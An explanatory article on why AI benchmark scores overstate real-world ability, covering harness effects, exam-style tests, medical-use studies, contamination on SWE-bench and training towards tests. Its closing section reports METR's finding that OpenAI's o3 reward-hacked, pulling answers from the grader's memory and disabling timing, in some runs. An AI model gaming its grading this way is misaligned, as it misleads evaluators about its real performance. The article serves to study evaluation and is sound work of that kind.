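# Why AI benchmark scores overstate real-world performance, and how to tell whether progress extends beyond coding

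## What a benchmark score measures

Benchmarks are the usual way to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt. Every model attempts the same tasks, and its score is its average mark. The tasks range from multiple-choice questions in medicine or law to programming jobs that take a skilled person hours. AI companies publish scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track progress over the years. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) observes that benchmarks also play a growing part in regulation.

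A model can score high on benchmarks and still not produce usable work. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That same month, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested these two models and four others on real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

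This case comes from one small research organisation, whose tasks are not representative of work elsewhere in the economy. It is useful because the organisation made both measurements on the same models, within weeks of each other. Knowing what goes into a score helps explain how both results can be right.

### From tasks to a score

A benchmark's makers first have to choose its tasks. For GDPval, a test of mostly office work, OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, picked 44 occupations whose work is largely digital, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. One task is to prepare a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment maker. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval with two tests whose tasks were chosen differently. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale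 AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Judges must be able to see or hear the result, so the set leans towards multimedia work such as product animations. For APEX-Agents, the company Mercor had investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers write 480 tasks, which reviewers then made harder, partly with the help of language models. Brand and Burnham could not tell how far these revisions had moved the tasks away from ordinary work.

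Benchmark makers also disagree about which domains (kinds of work, such as coding, tax or graphic design) belong in a test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to pick domains by their share of GDP, because they expect AI's effects to concentrate in a few fields. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. GDPx and a test based on GDP shares are both meant to measure economically valuable work, but a model's scores on them would reflect rather different kinds of work.

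A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies instructions, tools and memory. With a harness, a model can act as an agent, meaning that it works through many steps with tools such as a browser, files or a command line before it returns a result. Typical agent work includes filling in online forms and updating customer records. OSWorld tests agents on everyday computer tasks across several operating systems, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records a rise in accuracy on it from roughly 12% to 66.3%. On a newer version, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for its GPT-6 Astra, with roughly 40 minutes spent on each task.

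The harness can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, at its maximum reasoning effort, scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. At a lower effort setting, it scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

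OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, and once the history passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest moves too. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of dropping old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

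ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. Neither harness gives the "true" score, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. The scores become misleading when people repeat them without those labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, to two different harnesses. TNW acknowledged in the article that its own launch coverage had printed the comparison without that caveat.

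Benchmarks grade answers in different ways. In APEX-Agents, a language model checks each answer against a rubric, which is a list of facts the answer should contain. In GDPval, experts compare the model's output with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie. The way ties are counted can change the gap between two models. According to Brand and Burnham's figures, in February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while the ordinary GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting won 50% and tied 21%. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore leads by ten points if only wins count, but by three if ties also count as successes.

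The last step is to average the task scores, which gives each task a weight even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. GDPval has the same number of tasks for each occupation, so a plain average over the whole set counts every occupation equally, however many people work in it.

As models improve, benchmarks reach saturation, which means the leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software, rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, according to the blogger Simon Willison, and about six months later scores with the Provider Adapter were close to the maximum. ARC Prize calls the result a milestone but points out that the benchmark's games have fixed mechanics and closed goals, and that they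 do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### Marking by program and marking by judgement

In a checkable task, a program can quickly mark the result right or wrong. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are checkable because a program can run the repaired software through a series of tests. In a judgement task, only a knowledgeable person or a later outcome can tell how good the result is. For a newsletter article, a program can confirm that the links work and perhaps that the figures match their source, but an editor has to decide whether the argument is coherent and whether readers will follow it.

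Much professional work mixes tasks that are easy to check with tasks that aren't, and benchmark makers tend to test only the checkable part. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) argue that a data science project requires technical, analytical, communication and ethical skills together, but most benchmarks test them separately. They assembled 40 whole projects with rubrics instead. Most recent models did well on the structured tasks, but the ability to complete a whole project varied considerably between models.

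Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of construct validity in language model benchmarks, traces the steps from the phenomenon of interest to the task meant to elicit it, the metric, and the claim people make from the result. For ARC-AGI-3, the phenomenon is learning in an unfamiliar setting, the task is a set of games, the metric compares the model's moves with those of human players, and the claim is about how well the model learns. A harness that wipes the model's reasoning after each move weakens that claim, because a low score may then reflect lost memory as much as slow learning. In that instance, the test understated the model's ability to learn. A written exam in tax law would overstate a model's ability if it were offered as evidence that the model can run a tax practice.

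Outsiders often lack the information to judge whether a benchmark is valid. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a batch of eight benchmark reviews at Epoch in October, specialist reviewers verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four. Eight benchmarks is a small sample.

### Prediction within a domain and progress across domains

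Comparing test scores with results on the job can show whether a model that does well on a tax benchmark will also prepare returns well in an accounting firm. That comparison covers only one domain. Finding out whether models that have improved quickly at coding have also improved at tax requires measurements of both domains over time.

Whether benchmark scores overstate real-world performance and whether progress extends beyond coding are separate questions. People often confuse them, for instance when they take a new coding record as a sign that office work in general is about to change. Coding benchmarks might predict real coding work perfectly while models make no progress on tax work. Or models might be improving at the same rate in every domain, with every benchmark overstating their usefulness by the same margin.

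The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab maps benchmark results onto levels of human expertise. A model at its "Domain Expert" level matches or exceeds the accuracy of human experts on a specific set of closed-ended tasks. The lab wants to add messier tasks so that nobody takes the label to mean that the model is superior in every respect.

Models can rank differently in mathematics and software, even though work in both is highly checkable. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software version, 164 to 167. This comparison at one moment shows that the models' strengths differ, but not whether progress in mathematics tends to bring progress in software.

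### The four sources of the gap in one tax return

A benchmark score can differ from performance on the job because of the tasks chosen, the test conditions, the scoring rule and how results are averaged. An accountant preparing a client's tax return could encounter all four problems. The figures in this example are invented.

Someone writing an accounting test will naturally supply a set of figures and ask for the tax due, because a program can check the answer against a key. Much of an accountant's work comes before or after that calculation, and a model could be very bad at it without losing marks. The accountant has to chase the client for papers, notice when rental income on last year's return is missing from this year's papers and ask about it, and judge whether a home office deduction would survive an inspection.

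Test conditions also differ from those at work. In the test, the model gets one prompt and a tidy folder with everything it needs. Brand and Burnham found a similar setup in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files on purpose, but none of the three tests lets the model ask a question partway through. The accountant has duplicate scans, a colleague's half-finished file and a client who answers emails late, but can also phone to ask questions. Test conditions can also make a score too low, as they would if the harness lacked the firm's tax software. In the early runs of the Remote Labor Index, models similarly had little of the relevant software, and they had one hour for projects that had taken people 29 hours on average.

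A benchmark score also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a tax return has 20 entries, each worth one mark, and the model gets each entry right 95% of the time. Its average score is 95%. But the accountant can only file a return with no mistakes, so the client cares about how often the whole return is correct. If errors are independent, that happens 0.95^20, or about 36%, of the time. The rate would be higher if errors clustered in a few returns.

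An average score can hide poor performance on some types of task. Suppose a model prepares 100 tax returns for a test, and each is graded as fit to file or not. Eighty are for employees with a single salary, and the model gets 76 right. Twenty are for people with a business or foreign income, and it gets 6 right. The published score is 82%, but a firm that mostly serves small businesses will see accuracy closer to 30%. A single score that combines coding, tax and graphic design can hide differences between fields in the same way.

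### Why developers build benchmarks this way

Critics inside the field know most of this and still want benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, who wrote a recent book on the subject, regards these "standardized tests" as fundamentally broken but not beyond repair. Benchmarks are attractive because they cost less than the alternatives, anyone can repeat them, and they give every model the same test.

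Cost is a strong reason to use tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that evaluators need tests they can run automatically, quickly and often, which restricts them to clean, closed-ended tasks. It compares this to searching under a streetlight. Realistic tasks are expensive to write and keep up to date, so del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-Building Benchmarks*, had language models write the exams. The Remote Labor Index saved money by buying work that freelancers had already completed. Clients had originally paid an average of $600 per project, and the freelancers sold their finished samples for an average of $41, so about $10,000 bought work that would have cost about $144,000 to commission. Marking costs are harder to reduce. With three judges per project, as in the original study, testing one more model can require up to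 720 more expert judgements. ARC-AGI-3 is marked by a program, but the computing for a single run of Astra still cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

Repeatability also favours self-contained tasks. GDPval lets models search the live web, as an office worker would, but Brand and Burnham found that the test was already becoming outdated. Two of its public tasks linked to pages that no longer worked. About 5% were written from the perspective of a date that has now passed, such as a request for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that can look up what happened has an easier task than the expert who wrote it.

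ARC Prize keeps a plain harness, without features that real customers would switch on, because comparing models requires identical conditions. Epoch's test on its own work trades some of the advantages of a standard benchmark for realism. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) acknowledge in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the test takes more effort to run than most standard benchmarks, and its October round covered only 11 tasks.

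## Why expert exam scores do not predict performance on the job

When people call a model "PhD-level", they are usually referring to its score on exams written by academics. Two of the best known are GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers more than a hundred subjects. The questions are very hard, and models have improved on them quickly. But a program had to be able to mark the answers, so the writers had to leave out much of what professionals do.

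### How the questions are written and filtered

To build GPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark presented in 2024, Rein and colleagues paid people who had or were working towards a PhD to write questions in their own field. Another expert in the field tried each question and suggested improvements, the writer revised it, and a second expert tried the new version. Three people with similar training in other fields then tried it with unrestricted use of the web, spending more than half an hour per question on average. Across the full set, experts in the field got 65% right and the outsiders got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that the experts generally answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong.

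One organic chemistry question in GPQA describes two reactions in a row. A bright yellow colour appears after the first and disappears after the second. The candidate has to work out how many distinct isomers (molecules with the same atoms arranged differently) make up the final product and pick one of four numbers.

In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe how they kept questions that AI could already answer out of HLE. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped refine them, and the organisers published 2,500 and kept a private set in reserve. A $500,000 prize pool and the promise of co-authorship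 helped attract nearly 1,000 contributors. About 41% of the questions are in mathematics.

One published example, from ecology, asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and the answer is a single number. The rules required an unambiguous answer that experts in the field would accept, and prohibited open-ended questions and matters of interpretation.

In Rein and colleagues' study, each expert answered questions only from their own field. People with PhDs whom OpenAI later recruited scored about 70% on Diamond. The best models have scored above 90% since late 2025, so one model can now outscore chemists on chemistry and physicists on physics, which no single person could do. But these are exam scores, and they are weak evidence of what either people or models could do in a laboratory. HLE has no comparable human score, because its questions range from category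 theory to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew, and somebody who could answer one of them could not answer most of the others.

Models first scored close to zero on HLE, partly because the filter had removed the questions they could answer. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, and GPT-5, which came out after the exam, scored 25.3%. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* with 55.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. Stronger models have come out since. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, published scores are hard to compare because many leaderboards exclude models that use tools, and people often confuse results on the whole exam with results on the text-only questions.

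"Humanity's Last Exam" (HLE) expected models to come to score well on its questions. It said a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

### What an exam leaves out of a job

Suppose a lawyer's client has fallen out with a business partner. In a law exam, this dispute would fill about a page. The candidate could rely on every fact given, and the question at the end would be whether the partner was liable.

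An exam question states the client's problem, but a practicing lawyer may have to find out what it is. For example, a client comes in wanting to sue, and an hour later the lawyer learns that the client is mainly worried about a personal guarantee on the office lease, which a lawsuit would do nothing about.

The lawyer then has to track down documents, like the accountant with the tax return, and deal with people, neither of which an exam candidate has to do. The only signed copy of the partnership agreement may be in the partner's email account. The client may leave out embarrassing parts of the story, and the partner may be willing to settle after a polite phone call but not after a threatening letter.

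A legal case can take months. The lawyer has to remember what each side has promised, drop a theory when a new document contradicts it, and resume work on the case after two weeks on something else. A model answers a question on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in one stretch of reasoning. The Center for AI Safety and colleagues found that, for the models they examined in 2025, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning up to about 16,000 tokens (the word fragments models read and write) and then fell.

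Some useful work consists of noticing problems nobody asked about. For example, a lawyer reading a lease might notice that the client's insurance has lapsed. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work that includes spotting issues the client may have overlooked, the best model passes 10.8% of attempts, though the tasks require more than spotting issues.

The lawyer also has to answer for errors. A client can sue over bad advice and a regulator can take away a licence, so a lawyer who is unsure has good reason to admit it or ask a colleague. An exam that counts only correct answers gives the candidate no reason to leave a question blank. HLE does record how confident a model is in each answer, separately from the accuracy score. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 89 percentage points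 for GPT-4o and 50 for GPT-5, which would still be a serious problem in a lawyer.

Exams leave all of this out for human candidates too, but the omission usually does less harm. A law graduate who sits the bar exam has spent years in classes, offices and ordinary life, dealing with people and facing the consequences of missed deadlines. People tend to pick up these other skills over the same years as they learn the law, so an examiner can test the legal knowledge and take much of the rest on trust. Employers still check some of it by interviewing candidates and supervising beginners.

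A language model learns law mainly from text, and it can know far more law than any graduate without being equally strong in the other skills a lawyer needs. The exam is informative about people because their legal knowledge correlates with those skills, but that correlation need not hold for models. An exam score is therefore much weaker evidence of how well a model will do the job than it would be for a person. A model with a high score may still do the job well, since models also have strengths that exams miss, such as reading a thousand pages of email in minutes.

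### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in roughly the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test US law graduates normally must pass before they can practise. News outlets and legal scholars widely repeated the figure.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of the claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam. The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for its figure. The researchers who had run the simulated exam wrote in a footnote to a draft paper that a percentile chart, of a kind generally available online, would put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile. Martínez found that charts for the February exam in Illinois gave roughly that result for GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400. But most people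 who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters.

Martínez then compared the same score with other groups. GPT-4's estimated percentile falls as the group comes to resemble practising lawyers:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
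| All first-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows assume that scores follow a bell curve. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, rather than the 45th, among people who passed. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected the conclusion.

These percentiles are out of date, since current models are far stronger than GPT-4, but the difference between the columns is still informative. GPT-4 did much worse on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's work than multiple-choice questions are. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found several problems with the essay grading, so even the essay percentiles may be too high. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 also varied widely by exam. It gained 80 percentile points on the bar exam, 40 on the law school admission test and none on the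 writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants.

Some of Martínez's objections would apply even to a perfect score. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. People take it without books, but a model trained on a huge amount of text is effectively taking an open-book exam.

### When members of the public consulted the models

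Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well ordinary people can use a model's medical knowledge. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten written scenarios about everyday medical problems. Three doctors had developed the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that someone in that situation should consider.

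Participants chose one of five courses of action, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups used language models, one each with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 responses.

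When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

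Participants often gave the models incomplete information. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, well below their rate with the full text. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

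People also had trouble telling which of the models' suggestions were correct. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about 34% were correct. The conditions people put in their final answers were correct about 39% of the time, only slightly more often than the suggestions overall.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, but the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

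It would be unfair to blame the users, even though the models could name the conditions when they had all the facts, because doctors see the same kind of people. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so part of a doctor's job is to ask questions that bring out the important ones. In a written exam, the question writer has already picked out the important symptoms for the candidate.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam questions would have predicted the problem. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. The models mostly scored above the approximate pass mark of 60%, but these scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were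 right.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results on each scenario only weakly predicted people's choice of action and did not predict how often people named a relevant condition.

The study has clear limits. Its models date from 2024, and a current model may well ask better follow-up questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models' gains on medical benchmarks would carry over to real users. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine their symptoms, and people who are really ill might take more care or panic.

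Medical training doesn't necessarily enable people to use AI well. The paper cites an earlier study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which physicians made only slightly better diagnoses with a language model. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. Much of the difficulty seems to come from passing information between the person and the model.

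### When the AI asks the questions

In Bean and colleagues' study, participants decided what to tell the model. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system takes the lead in gathering information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the system and a benchmark, SDBench, based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. At each step, a doctor or an AI can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the case file and uses it to respond to questions and test orders. The benchmark also adds up what the tests would cost.

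MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026, in Chinese), one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another picks tests, and a third looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis. A fourth watches the costs, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

DoNews also retells a case from the study. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own concentrated on nerve disorders, ordered a string of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with very little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. The harness makes a considerable difference here, as it did with ARC-AGI-3. In the 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO raised the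 accuracy of off-the-shelf models by an average of 11 percentage points.

The latest results for MAI-DxO, Microsoft's AI diagnostic system, appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the journal's cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

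This is good evidence that AI can do more than answer questions somebody else has prepared. Deciding what to ask is one of the skills that ordinary exams don't test, and MAI-DxO's choices led to the right diagnosis far more often than the physicians' did. Its lead was smaller on the typical cases, but still large, at 33 points rather than 47. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the physicians because they worked alone. A doctor with a patient as puzzling as the ones in the journal would probably call in a specialist.

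The Gatekeeper has the complete file, so it is also a much easier source of information than a patient, who may be frightened, forgetful or embarrassed. Bean and colleagues' results with simulated patients are a reason for caution here, although their simulated patients had to decide which symptoms to mention, while the Gatekeeper only has to respond to requests.

Simulated cases leave out other parts of medicine as well. Each case in the journal has a diagnosis to find, whereas many people who visit a doctor have nothing serious or recover before anyone finds the cause. The simulation also ends with the diagnosis, so nobody has to treat the patient, persuade them to take the medicine or see them again when it doesn't work. A wrong diagnosis doesn't hurt anyone. Since the journal's cases are published, some could also be in the models' training data, a problem known as contamination.

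An earlier study, published in *Science* in April 2026, used real patients' records. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on cases from the hospital's emergency department, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). They graded its diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission. The model's diagnosis was correct or close to correct in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

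This part of the study used records from 76 real emergency cases, but hospital staff had already questioned the patients and decided what to write down. MAI-DxO had to gather its own information, but only from a simulation.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients at Beth Israel. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact directly with the system, and that researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. Microsoft hasn't given a start date. The comparison should show how well the system can get information from people who are ill, but it would take a different study to find out whether they recover faster.

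## How a score can exceed the ability it is meant to measure

GPT-4 did answer the bar exam's multiple-choice questions well, though this was weak evidence that it could do a lawyer's job. But a score can overstate even the narrow ability a test is meant to measure. A model can pass a programming test because it has seen the answer before, has practised on very similar tasks or has tampered with the marking. It may also pass because the marking checks too little, or because its harness gave it help that other models lacked. Most of the careful evidence on these problems comes from coding, where researchers can rerun a model's work and read it line by line.

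### Contamination

AI companies train models on text from the internet, which often includes benchmark questions and sometimes their answers. A model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. This can happen even if the exact question wasn't in the training data, because a forum discussion or a program's release notes can contain enough of the answer.

SWE-bench is especially exposed because it is built from public material: problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects, and the fixes that developers accepted. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Tests that the model isn't shown then check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the software still works. To make SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500.

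By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it explained that models had seen some of the answers, and that many of the problems they still failed had faulty tests.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every problem. GPT-5 was given the correct fix and had 15 turns to find a prompt that would make the other model reproduce what it had memorized. Another model judged how much task-specific information this produced, and OpenAI checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its prompts. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a problem's ID number, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for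 word.

This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points that added to their scores. The faulty tests better indicate where memory would matter. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the problem description didn't specify. For example, the tests for one fix to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features the model hadn't been asked to add.

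Faults like these make the score too low for a model that solves the problem without having memorized the original fix. But they also help a model that has memorized it, because that model can use the function name the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and the model's reasoning recalled roughly which release had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required.

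The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that had not memorized the fixes would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Epoch AI estimated a lower share of flawed problems, 5% to 10%, which would leave more room for improvement without memorization.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reviewers found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were also broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% must come from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions. On others,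 a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

A more direct check is to test a model on newly written questions. If it does much worse on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, it had probably memorized some of the old ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that its training data described these flaws, so it assembled a new set from flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine dating from June to August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0%.

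Memory may not explain the whole drop. The new set has only 20 flaws, and some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%. The new flaws could also be harder. Astra stayed well ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 78.5% on the old set and 5.5% on the new one (11.5% when OpenAI relaxed a limit on the number of steps). The old benchmark ranked the two models correctly but was a poor guide to how often either would succeed against recently discovered flaws.

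### Training towards the test

A company can raise a model's score even if the model has never seen the test. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned high marks. This works best with tasks that a program can mark, which benchmark makers also prefer. Companies can write practice tasks themselves, have a model generate them, or order them from suppliers such as Scale, Mercor and Surge. All three have also helped make benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents and DAYJOB.

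*How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from December 2025, describes how targeted training could inflate a model's result on one of the best-known charts of AI progress. The chart comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, and shows each model's estimated time horizon. This is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In 2025 the leading models had time horizons of between one and four hours. METR had only 14 tasks of that length, most of which involved hacking contests or machine learning, and their topics were public. Anyone could order a large batch of similar tasks for training, and with so few tasks in the test, solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon.

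According to the post, the chart measures exactly the skills companies are working on, so a rising line is little evidence of progress in other kinds of work. The post doesn't accuse any company of training models on software and security work to look good on the chart, since companies have commercial reasons to do so anyway.

The post's evidence for an effect on any particular model is thin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of METR's tasks lasting one to two hours, but none of the six lasting two to four hours. Most of those six were hacking contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic had been wary of training its models to hack. That could be right, but with only six tasks, the result could also be due to chance. A researcher on METR's original paper disagreed with parts of the post, but listed the small number and narrow range of tasks among the measure's main weaknesses. METR has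 since enlarged the task set.

A good reply to this criticism is that practice also teaches useful skills. A learner driver who rehearses the manoeuvres on the driving test gets better at parking. If a model's practice tasks are varied and close enough to real work, the model improves at the work, and its score should rise. OpenAI says that Astra received "targeted training for professional environments", as a company selling software to offices should provide. Astra's results on the new set of browser flaws are also some evidence of real skill in security work. It did far better than Sol on flaws that were only months old, and during the test it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

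Training towards a test is harder to detect than contamination, because there are no memorized answers to find. Researchers can compare progress on the kinds of task companies train for with progress elsewhere. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found it on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have explicitly targeted both areas, and programs can easily check the answers. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark where models work without external tools. Epoch suggests that this may be because recent training hasn't focused on that setup, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare against.

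Much of the rise in coding scores therefore reflects real improvement at programming, but the rise is far weaker evidence that models have improved at work nobody has trained them to do.

### Cheating on the scoring rule

A model can also get a high score by exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives several examples from OpenAI's o3. In one, METR asked o3 to write a program that would do a calculation as fast as possible on a graphics chip. o3's code searched the grading program's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled part of the timing mechanism, so the program appeared to take almost no time.

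The rate of cheating varied widely between tests. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, including every run of one task. METR suspects that cheating was more common on RE-Bench partly because models could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass and may have drawn their attention to the possibility. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran them in a different harness.

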